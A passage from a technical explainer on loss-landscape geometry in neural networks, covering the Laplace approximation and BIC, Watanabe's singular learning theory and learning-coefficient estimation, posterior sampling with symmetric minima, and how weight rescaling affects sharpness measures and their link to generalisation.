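The same formula can also be used to remove the effect of training data from a model. *GIF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to graph neural networks, where deleting one node also changes the predictions for its neighbours, but derives the update by assuming a strictly convex loss. A formal guarantee of deletion usually requires that any outcome be about equally likely after deletion and after retraining without the data, up to a factor set by one parameter and a small additive slack set by another. Guo and colleagues could prove this for convex losses, where a zero gradient identifies the retrained weights. *SoK* (2026), a survey, lists several methods for non-convex networks. Some still take approximate Newton steps, while others use noisy gradient descent or noisy fine-tuning, where the guarantee comes from the noise, as in differential privacy.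 With enough noise, researchers can compare the distributions of the updated and retrained models in a proof without knowing which minimum retraining would have reached. The noise that hides the deleted example also reduces accuracy, because it disturbs what the network learned from the others.

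## Model evidence and uncertainty when minima are degenerate

A Bayesian analysis can average over many weight settings instead of choosing one minimiser. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings that describes what we believe before seeing data, and updates it to a posterior, the distribution given the data. Averaging a network's predictions over the posterior shows how uncertain they are. Averaging the probability of the data over the prior gives the model's evidence, which statisticians use to compare models of different sizes. Both averages are integrals over all the weights. The classical way to compute them approximates the posterior with a bell curve around one minimum, which requires a single minimum with an invertible Hessian.

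### The Laplace approximation and BIC

Suppose each desired output is the network's output plus normal noise of variance 1. The probability of n examples is then proportional to e^(-nL(w)), where L is now half the average squared error. The evidence is proportional to the integral of e^(-nL(w)) × prior(w) over all weight settings. Approximating this integral takes three steps.

1. Near the minimiser w*, replace L(w) with L(w*) + ½(w - w*)ᵀH(w - w*), where H is the Hessian, and treat the prior as constant.
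2. The posterior becomes a normal distribution centred on w* with covariance H⁻¹/n. This is the Laplace approximation.
3. The area under this bell curve has a simple formula, and minus its logarithm gives

-log evidence ≈ nL(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constant,

where d is the number of weights and det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

In 1978 Gideon Schwarz kept only the terms that grow with n. The result, nL(w*) + (d/2) log n, is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). It adds ½ log n per weight because n examples determine a weight to within about 1/√n, so the share of its prior range that still fits the data shrinks as n^(-1/2).

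*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) calls a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Hessian is positive definite at every weight setting. Otherwise the model is singular, and BIC can be wrong. Having several minima is a separate problem from having a singular Hessian. The loss w⁴ has a single minimiser, where the Hessian is singular, while a tanh network with no spare units has many minimisers, each of which can have an invertible Hessian.

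### Separate copies only need counting

If the prior treats all h hidden units alike, the h! reordered copies of a minimum are equal peaks in the posterior. As long as the peaks don't overlap, the evidence is h! times the contribution of one peak, so its logarithm rises by log h!. With 512 units, the increase is about 2,686. In a tanh layer, sign flips add another 355.

This correction doesn't grow with n, so BIC's main term is still right, and the correction is small by comparison. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 512 units, which has 407,050 weights, BIC's penalty on 60,000 images is about 2.2 million. But a difference of 5 in log evidence means odds of about 150 to 1, and the correction is about 1,519 larger for 512 units than for 256. Comparing the two widths using a single peak for each could therefore wrongly favour the narrower network.

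Predictions need no correction, because all the copies give the same outputs and averaging over one copy gives the same answer as averaging over all of them. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) proves this for networks with finitely many symmetries and a prior that is the same for every copy.

### Valleys change the penalty

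In a valley, det H is zero and the bell curve is infinitely wide along the floor. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures volumes instead of using the bell curve. The factor e^(-nL(w)) is close to its maximum where the loss exceeds its lowest value, L*, by much less than 1/n, and negligible where it exceeds L* by much more. The evidence is therefore roughly e^(-nL*) times the prior probability that the loss is within 1/n of L*.

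What matters, then, is how fast the volume V(ε) of weight settings within ε of the lowest loss shrinks as ε goes to zero. Under certain technical conditions, Watanabe proved that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m-1).

The number λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Setting ε = 1/n gives

-log evidence ≈ nL* + λ log n - (m - 1) log log n + constant.

If the loss is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, the region where it is within ε of its minimum is an ellipsoid with widths proportional to √ε, so the region's volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The exponent λ is therefore d/2, which gives the BIC penalty. For the two-weight model f(x) = abx, with 10,000 examples that all have input 1, the penalty depends on the true slope.

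| Excess loss | Weights within ε of the lowest loss | λ | m | Penalty at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(a - 1)² + ½(b - 1)², an ordinary bowl | disc with area proportional to ε | 1 | 1 | 9.2 |
| ½(ab - 1)², true slope 1 | strip along the curve, width proportional to √ε | ½ | 1 | 4.6 |
| ½(ab)², true slope 0 | cross around the two axes, area proportional to √ε log(1/ε) | ½ | 2 | 2.4 |

The BIC penalty is 9.2 in every row because it counts only the weights. When the true slope is 1, only movement across the valley changes the function, so only one dimension adds to the actual penalty. When the true slope is 0, the valley is two crossing lines, and the low-loss region widens where they meet. This extra volume lowers the penalty by log log n, or about 2.2.

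The table leaves out the constants. With independent standard normal priors on a and b, and data whose average output equals the true slope, the exact penalties are 5.7 for slope 1 and 3.2 for slope 0. The one-weight model f(x) = bx has exact penalties of 5.1 for slope 1 and 4.6 for slope 0. BIC would favour the one-weight model by odds of 100 to 1, whatever the slope. The true odds are only 1.8 to 1 in its favour when the slope is 1, and about 4 to 1 against it when the slope is 0. The evidence favours the larger model in that case because a product of two random weights is more often near zero than a single random weight is.

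Computing λ exactly means finding new coordinates in which the excess loss is a product of powers, which is called resolving the singularity. In the last row of the table, the loss already has that form, and each of the two weights gives the value ½, so m = 2. For most models, finding these coordinates is too hard. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list a few families with known coefficients, including mixture models and linear networks of any depth. They also give the first algorithm guaranteed to work for two-weight models whose loss behaves like a polynomial, and they found that adding layers that reuse the same weights can lower λ. The simplest case is f(x) = w^k x with true slope 0, where the excess loss is proportional to w^(2k) and λ = 1/(2k).

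### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to the weights in a small ball around one minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a way to estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, they draw weight settings with probability proportional to

exp(-nβL(w) - (γ/2)||w - w*||²),

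where β = 1/log n weakens the pull of the data and γ keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the samples - loss at w*).

The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes a small gradient step on a batch of examples, moves the weights slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. Along any curved direction, the noise raises the loss by 1/(2nβ) on average, however strong the curvature. Once the rise in loss is multiplied by nβ, each curved direction contributes ½, each direction in which the loss grows as the fourth power contributes ¼, and each completely flat direction contributes nothing. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example w1² + w2⁴ + w3⁴, which has λ = 1. Its Hessian at zero has zero curvature along w2 and w3, as it would if the loss were flat in those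 directions.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived the exact coefficients, and found it accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. They then estimated the coefficient for ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their training settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

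### Stages of training in small transformers

Singular learning theory predicts that a posterior can change abruptly as data accumulate. Suppose one region of weight space has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a learning coefficient 50 higher. With n data points, its advantage of 0.01n outweighs its larger penalty of 50 log n only when n passes about 54,500. Below that, the posterior favours the simpler region with the higher loss.

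Hoogland and colleagues looked for similar changes during ordinary training. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights, estimated the coefficient at many points in training, and used plateaus in the curve to divide training into stages. They then examined what the model had learned in each stage.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which word tends to follow which |
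| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use word positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
| after 17,000 | They found no significant change |

The coefficient fell during the third stage, while the loss kept improving. Hoogland and colleagues saw larger falls in a second transformer, which learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. These falls happened as many weights in its normalisation layers shrank to zero, which left the output insensitive to other weights. In the regression model, Hessian statistics did not show the stage boundaries as clearly as the coefficient did. Similar stages appeared with other random seeds.

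The match between plateaus and new abilities is suggestive, but Hoogland and colleagues studied only two small models and looked for abilities after drawing the boundaries. They don't claim that a change in degeneracy causes a change in behaviour. The link to the theory is an analogy, because the theory describes a posterior as data accumulate, while the experiments follow single networks over time. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the estimator to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward.

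### Can the estimates be trusted?

Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of the weights, including rescaling, preserves the learning coefficient. Rescaling can change the estimate, however, because the γ term penalises distance in the original weights, just as damping does for influence functions. Along a direction with curvature h, the estimate is ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) instead of ½. With the values Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, γ = 100 and nβ of about 22, the estimate for the two-weight network would be about 0.15 at (1, 1) and 0.48 at (10, 0.1), although the true coefficient is ½ at both points. Both estimates approach ½ as nβ grows relative to γ.

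A language model has curvatures of all sizes, with no gap above zero, so the choice of γ affects how many directions count. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that changing only γ shifted the estimate for one trained model log-linearly. It also reports that a step size that is too small can keep the sampler near its starting point and give an estimate near zero. Absolute values therefore mean little for such models, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between networks measured under the same settings.

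The sampler can also fail. Convergence proofs for SGLD typically assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that this assumption fails for linear networks with two or more layers, because the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N. They tested five samplers on linear networks with known coefficients and 100,000 to 100 million weights. SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged. Versions that adapt the step for each weight did better over a wider range of step sizes. On a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning, while the best adaptive version failed visibly.

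Even a perfect sampler can give an inaccurate estimate at realistic sample sizes. For the two-weight model with true slope 0, n = 10,000 and standard normal priors, it would return 0.38 instead of 0.5, because the effect of the log log n term fades slowly as n grows. Noise in the loss also causes error. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.0001 in the average loss shifts the estimate by 7. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) studies this error on the toy loss u²v², which corresponds to the slope-0 case above.

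The method is also limited by the compute it needs. Measuring the 3-million-weight language model throughout training took about 200 GPU hours, though later runs with fewer samples took much less time. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the volume around a network directly, which needs far fewer samples. The estimator also relies on an unproved conjecture by Lau and colleagues that replacing the small ball with the γ term leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on γ.

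Joar Skalse raised a different objection in 2023, about what the coefficient means. A preference for weights with a low coefficient cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions, since the coefficient measures only how easily a particular model represents a function. Lau and colleagues accept this and give an example:

f(x; w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 - w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the truth, λ is ½. If f₂ is the truth, λ is 1/16, so with 10,000 examples the model pays 4.6 for the simple function and 0.6 for the complicated one. They suspect that real networks don't behave this way, but that is an open question.

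### Sampling a posterior full of copies

Some researchers try to sample the whole posterior, not just the neighbourhood of one minimum. The symmetric copies of each minimum seem to be a serious obstacle, since a tanh layer of 128 units has about 10²⁵⁴ of them. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) lists sorting the biases, adding fixed offsets and using skip connections as ways to remove them.

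Wiese and colleagues argue that predictions don't need any of this, because samples can stay scattered across the copies as long as they cover every different function. They recommend many short, independent chains instead of one long one. If the posterior contains three different functions, which chains find with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, then by their bound 1,274 chains are enough to find all three with probability 0.99. The bound is very loose, since a direct calculation gives 56 chains. With 1,274 chains, they matched or beat a single long chain and a ten-network ensemble in 16 of 18 comparisons on small regression problems.

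They also removed the symmetries from the samples of a network with three tanh units. On one dataset only one peak remained, so a single bell curve would have been a reasonable approximation. On another, three peaks remained, each representing a different function, and a single bell curve would have missed two of them. Their main results don't cover ReLU networks, because rescaling gives infinitely many copies.

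Rügamer extends the earlier result on weight decay and spare units to the posterior of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using a normal prior in place of weight decay. Without spare units, the posterior shrinks to equal spikes at the reordered copies as data accumulate. With spare units, uncertainty about the function still vanishes, but the weights remain uncertain because the data don't determine how units divide a contribution that one could make alone. When two units with five inputs divide a single unit's contribution, each provides half on average, with a standard deviation of 0.19, however large the dataset. Samples from networks of 5 to 40 units, trained on data from a 5-unit network, closely matched these predictions.

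Rügamer also proves that a sampler that moves smoothly and treats all units alike almost surely stays within one ordering of the units. In the experiments, even a sampler that breaks these assumptions rarely crossed between orderings. Chains therefore waste less time on redundant copies than one would expect from the number of copies. But comparing weights between chains is a misleading way to check convergence, because two chains can make identical predictions while in different copies. Comparing outputs is safer.

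### Where the Laplace approximation still works

Adding the prior's curvature to the Hessian, as weight decay does, makes it possible to fit a Gaussian even in a valley. For the two-weight model with true slope 1 and standard normal priors, the precision matrix at each posterior peak then has eigenvalues of about 20,000 across the valley and 2 along it. When both branches of the valley are counted, the Laplace formula gives a penalty of 5.6, compared with the exact value of 5.7. BIC is inaccurate because it penalizes both directions as if the data determined them.

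Predictions need more care because the bell curve extends along straight lines while the valley bends, so weights drawn from the bell curve soon leave the valley floor. A common fix is to replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights, f(x; w*) + (gradient of f) · (w - w*), and use the bell curve only with that approximation. The gradient of f has no component along a symmetry direction, so the large uncertainty in that direction doesn't affect the approximation's output.

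| Distribution of the slope | True slope 1 | True slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 ± 0.01 | 0 ± 0.009 |
| Laplace, weights put into the network | 0.75 ± 0.35 | 0 ± 1 |
| Laplace, linearised network | 1 ± 0.01 | 0 ± 0 |

When the true slope is 0, the trained weights sit at the crossing of the two lines, where the Hessian of the loss and the gradient of f are both zero. The bell curve there is just the prior, the linearised version gives zero uncertainty, and the Laplace evidence gives a penalty of 0 instead of 3.2. The same problem arises when weight decay shrinks a spare hidden unit to zero. Linearisation therefore works for networks with smooth valleys but still gives wrong results at crossings.

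Applying the Laplace approximation only to the last layer, with the earlier layers fixed, avoids both problems, because a convex loss with a normal prior is strongly convex in the last layer's weights. But the result ignores all uncertainty about the earlier layers. When separate runs find different functions, Wiese and colleagues suggest a mixture of Laplace approximations, one around each solution. The mixture can leave out the reordered copies, since they would add nothing to its predictions.

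## Measuring the flatness of a minimum

The Hessian that sets the width of the Laplace approximation's bell curve also measures how flat a minimum is. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks at flat minima predict new data better than networks at sharp ones. The loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift hardly changes the loss at the bottom of a wide basin. In 2016, Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea when they found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method from 2021, lowers the highest loss in a small ball around the weights and often improves test accuracy.

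### Three measures that rescaling changes

Researchers usually measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, in one of three ways:

- the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction;
- the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and is proportional to the average rise in loss after a small random change of the weights;
- the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the minimum, which is about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue when ρ is small.

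All three depend on distances in weight space, which rescaling changes. At the minimiser (c, 1/c) of the two-weight example, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and 2(c² + 1/c²), so its largest eigenvalue equals its trace.

| Minimiser | Largest eigenvalue and trace | Largest rise in loss within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.021 |
| (2, 0.5) | 8.5 | 0.044 |
| (10, 0.1) | 200 | 1.0 |

All three networks compute f(x) = x, so they do equally well on any test set. At weights (10, 0.1), a step of 0.1 can take the second weight to 0 or 0.2, which changes the slope of f from 1 to 0 or 2.

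### Sharp copies of every good minimum

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that, for ReLU networks in general, every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has a copy that computes the same function but whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. Shrinking one layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's to compensate produces such a copy, because it raises the curvature along the shrunken weights.

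In deeper networks, rescaling the weights can make many Hessian eigenvalues large at once without changing the function the network computes. If the Hessian at a minimum has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest weight matrix has m entries, then for any chosen bound, some rescaled copy of the network has at least r − m eigenvalues above it. The digit classifier with three hidden layers of 512 units has 5,120 weights in its last matrix. If its Hessian has 600,000 positive eigenvalues, one for each target, rescaling can make all but 5,120 of them as large as we like.

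Measuring how much the loss can rise within a ball around the minimum has the same problem. Rescaling can shrink a layer until the length of its weight vector equals the ball's radius. The ball then contains a point where that layer's weights are all zero and the network gives the same output for every input.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had defined flatness as the size of the connected region where the loss stays low, and this measure fails in the opposite way. In the two-weight example, the region is a strip along the curve ab = 1. It gets narrower as a grows, but its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues show that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is infinitely flat in this sense, as long as neither layer is zero. (The learning coefficient avoids the problem by measuring only how fast the low-loss volume near a minimum shrinks.)

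For each of these measures of flatness, the results refute the claim that a network must be at a flat minimum to generalise well. They do not show that the flatness of the minima found by training is accidental. Dinh and colleagues accept the empirical finding that, among minima reached by ordinary training, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

The stability limit 2/η also restricts which copies training can reach. With η = 0.1, a run can end at (1, 1) or (2, 0.5) but not at (10, 0.1). The sharpness of a trained network therefore partly reflects the step size used to train it. If the step size also affects test accuracy, sharpness and test accuracy will be correlated even if sharpness itself has no effect on accuracy.

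Dinh and colleagues make a second argument that does not rely on symmetry. If we write a weight w as 10u and train u instead, the curvature becomes 100 times larger, although the network can represent the same functions. Any measure of flatness depends on how we measure distance, and the weights themselves don't determine a natural way to do that.

### Measuring relative to the size of the weights

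One fix is to measure changes in the weights relative to their size. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, multiplies curvature by squared weight size. For the weight a in the two-weight example, this product is a² × 2b², which equals 2 at every minimiser.

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues also introduced in 2021, is the largest rise in loss over all changes δ with

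(δ₁/w₁)² + (δ₂/w₂)² + ... ≤ ρ².

Rescaling multiplies a weight and its permitted change by the same factor, so the measure stays the same. For small ρ, the measure equals ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries H_ij |w_i| |w_j|. In the two-weight example, every entry of this matrix is 2, so the largest eigenvalue is 4 at all three points in the table.

Adaptive sharpness stays the same under symmetries that rescale individual weights, but it can change under rotations, which leave the ordinary largest eigenvalue unchanged. The linear network f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, trained on the same example, has a solution with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other two weights zero. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees gives another solution with all four weights about 0.71. The ordinary largest eigenvalue is 4 at both solutions, but the adaptive version is 4 at the first and 2 at the second.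 This matters for transformers because the weights in their attention heads can also be rotated without changing the network's output.

### Treating all copies as one point

A more general fix is to treat all the symmetry copies of a network as a single point, which gives a space called a quotient. In the two-weight example, each curve of constant ab becomes one point, labelled by the slope p = ab. The loss is then (p - 1)², which has a second derivative of 2 and no valley. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about networks with one hidden layer, where part of the degeneracy comes from the weights rather than the function.

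To measure flatness on the quotient, we still have to choose how to measure changes in p, for example directly or relative to p. If the desired output is y, the curvature at the minimum is 2 under the direct measure and 2y² under the relative one. A network that learns slope 10 is therefore as flat as one that learns slope 1 under the direct measure, but 100 times as sharp under the relative one. Both measures give every copy of a network the same curvature, so symmetry doesn't determine which to use.

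da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, try both. Their geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss after travelling a distance ρ along the quotient's equivalent of straight lines. With the relative yardstick and ρ = 0.1, it is about 0.023 at every minimiser of the two-weight example, and with the direct one it is 0.020. They extend both yardsticks to pairs of matrices that enter the network only through their product, such as an attention head's query and key matrices. No exact formula for the paths is known in that case, so they use a second-order approximation. The formulas also assume that the columns of each matrix are linearly independent, and a small added constant covers matrices that fall short.

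Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, connects flatness on the quotient to test error. The measure is the trace of the Hessian there, for squared-error loss and networks that fit their data exactly. Miyagawa proves three results:

1. If steps of stochastic gradient descent on the quotient do not, on average, push the network away from a minimum, the trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size.
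2. The average squared slope of the network's output at the training inputs is at most a constant K times the trace.
3. The test error is at most 2νε²(K × trace + S²) + 4M²δ.

In the third result, a share 1 - δ of test inputs must lie within ε of a training input, and ν limits how many can lie near the same training input. S bounds the steepness of the true function, and M bounds the size of the outputs. The network must also be linear in its input within each neighbourhood.

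The condition on test inputs is restrictive for high-dimensional data, as Miyagawa acknowledges, because typical high-dimensional inputs lie far from one another. Miyagawa tested networks of 6 to 40 ReLU units with 4 inputs and 25 training examples, and drew every test input from within 0.15 of a training input. Of 32 runs, 28 fitted the data, and all 28 had test errors below the bound. The theory does not yet cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and Miyagawa offers no evidence from deep networks.

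The first result also describes gradient descent on the quotient, which nobody uses. Ordinary gradient descent updates the weights, so its stability depends on which copy of the minimum it is near. In the two-weight example, gradient descent on the quotient with the direct yardstick is stable for any step size up to 1, while ordinary gradient descent at (10, 0.1) is stable only up to 0.01.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) measures sharpness by the trace of G⁻¹H. H is the Hessian of the loss, and G is the Fisher matrix, which describes how much the predicted probabilities change when the weights change. A smooth reparametrization of the weights transforms G and H in the same way, so the trace stays the same.

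The proof requires G to have an inverse, but continuous symmetries rule this out, just as they do for the Hessian. With a pseudoinverse instead, the trace can reduce to a count of the curved directions. This happens when a network fits its data exactly and the loss is minus the log-probability of the data, because G and H are then equal on the training inputs. In the two-weight example, the trace is 1 at every minimiser. Ahmed and colleagues report that the measure tracks test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than the ordinary trace. However, their experiments use only the diagonal of each matrix and add a damping constant, so the correlation must come from those approximations or from imperfect fitting.

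### Comparing the flattest copies

Rescaling can make any minimum as sharp as we like, but there is a limit to how flat it can make one. In the two-weight example, the trace never falls below 4. For a network with slope p, the smallest trace among the rescaled copies is 4|p|, which occurs when the two weights have equal size.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (*Flatness and Generalization*, 2026) compare networks with one hidden layer and activations such as ReLU by the trace of each network's flattest copy. For ReLU units with incoming weights of length 1, this trace is roughly √d times the sum of the absolute output weights, where d is the number of inputs. The lowest weight decay penalty over all copies is proportional to the same sum, so preferring the flattest copy is close to preferring small weights.

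One theoretical result concerns normally distributed inputs, with as many training examples as input dimensions, whose labels depend on only a few directions of the input. Networks that fit the data with hidden units pointing nearly at right angles to those directions generalise badly. With n examples and ReLU units, even the flattest copies of such networks have a sharpness at least about √n times the lowest possible value, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples, that is 100 times. The flattest networks of all do generalise, and their test loss approaches the best possible as n grows.

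That second theorem applies only if the labels have almost no noise. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, the noise must be of order 0.00007 or smaller, for labels of typical size 1. Some network of the same kind must also approximate the true function with a similarly small error.

The experiments used 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units. Vardhan and colleagues did not train the networks in the ordinary way. They fixed the hidden units at various angles to the true directions and solved for the output weights that gave the flattest copy. When the labels summed five functions of different directions, the flattest solutions had the lowest test loss for every activation they tried. This failed for ReLU when the labels depended on one direction, and it also failed for a function of 50 directions that a network with one hidden layer cannot represent well. Vardhan and colleagues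 also discuss counterexamples by Wen and colleagues (2023) and Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in which each input coordinate takes only two values and some of the flattest solutions generalise badly.

### Tests on trained networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on hundreds of models. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that sharpness and test error rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value near 1 would mean that the flatter of two models almost always has the lower test error.

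| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test errors from 22% to 37% | near zero or negative |
| 72 copies of CLIP, an image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | no useful prediction on ImageNet; on altered images such as sketches, flatter models did worse |
| 50 copies of BERT that differed only in random seed | at most 0.04, although errors on one diagnostic test ran from 45% to 95% |
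| ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 | strong among models with the same data augmentation; 0.30 or -0.36 overall, depending on the version of the measure |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | as low as -0.68 |

Sharpness was correlated with the learning rate, and higher rates tend to give flatter models. A high learning rate often helps a network that trains from scratch, but during fine-tuning it can destroy useful pretrained features, which may be why the flatter CLIP models did worse on altered images. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that people should stop making blanket claims that flatter minima generalise better.

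Da Silva and colleagues attribute part of this failure to symmetries that adaptive sharpness doesn't account for. In an attention layer with a single full-width head, an invertible matrix can change the query and key weights together without changing the layer's output. The same is true of the value and output weights, so half the layer's weights are redundant. The next table gives rank correlations between sharpness and the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. It includes diagonal linear networks, which consist of two-weight networks side by side, one per input coordinate. For these, the gap is the test loss.

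| Models | Adaptive | Geodesic, relative yardstick | Geodesic, direct yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks | -0.68 | -0.83 | -0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | -0.41 | -0.71 | -0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, sentence pairs | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Accounting for the symmetries strengthened every correlation, but the sharper models generalised better in the first two rows and the flatter ones did in the third. Because da Silva and colleagues cannot yet explain why the correlation changes sign, the measure is hard to use on a new task. The BERT evidence is also weak, since the generalisation gaps of the 35 models all lay between about 10% and 11%.

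Diagonal networks suggest where such reversals come from. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with suitable scaling and simple data, the average-case version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute slopes, while the worst-case version equals the largest one. If the true function uses only a few inputs, a good network has a few large slopes, so it looks flat by the average-case measure and sharp by the worst-case measure used in the table. Removing the symmetries doesn't settle which measure to use, because the right choice depends on the data.

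A single sharpness value for a whole network may also hide important differences between layers. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) studies weighted averages of CLIP's weights before and after fine-tuning. The sharpness of individual layers tracked how well these averages performed on unfamiliar kinds of images, but overall sharpness did not.

### Weight size and weight distance

Rescaling also makes a weight's size an unreliable sign of its importance. Magnitude pruning, a standard way to shrink a network, deletes the smallest weights. Suppose a network has two linear hidden units, one with weights 0.1 and 10 and the other with weights 0.5 and 0.5. The units add slopes of 1 and 0.25. Deleting the smallest weight removes the first unit's contribution and leaves a slope of 0.25, whereas deleting either weight of the second unit would leave a slope of 1.

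Comparing ReLU units by the length of their incoming weights (including the bias) times the length of their outgoing weights avoids this mistake, because the product is the same for every rescaled copy of the network. Pruning by raw weight size can still work on ordinary networks, probably because training from small random weights keeps each unit's incoming and outgoing weights roughly balanced in length.

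The other measurement is the distance between two networks' weights, which can be large even when the networks compute the same function. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 apart and compute the same function, while (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 1 apart and compute x and 0. Miyagawa describes a remedy from Pittorino and colleagues (2022), who normalised each hidden unit and matched the order of the units before studying the landscape. To normalise a unit, they rescaled its incoming weights to length 1 and multiplied its outgoing weights by the original length.

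Earlier, weight matching aligned two networks, A and B, that compute |x| and 0.99|x|. Their distance shrinks with each step:

| Preparation | Distance between A and B |
|---|---|
| None | 2.84 |
| Reorder B's units | 0.20 |
| Reorder and normalise | 0.014 |

The last number is in proportion to the difference between the functions. It still depends on the normalisation convention. Giving each unit's two weights equal size, instead of fixing the incoming one at length 1, would make the distance 0.010. Normalising first also keeps rescaling from changing ordinary sharpness, because it sends all three minimisers in the first table to (1, 1), where the largest eigenvalue is 4.

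The preparation is less complete in larger networks, because matching may not find the best order of the units, and spare units leave extra freedom even after a perfect match.
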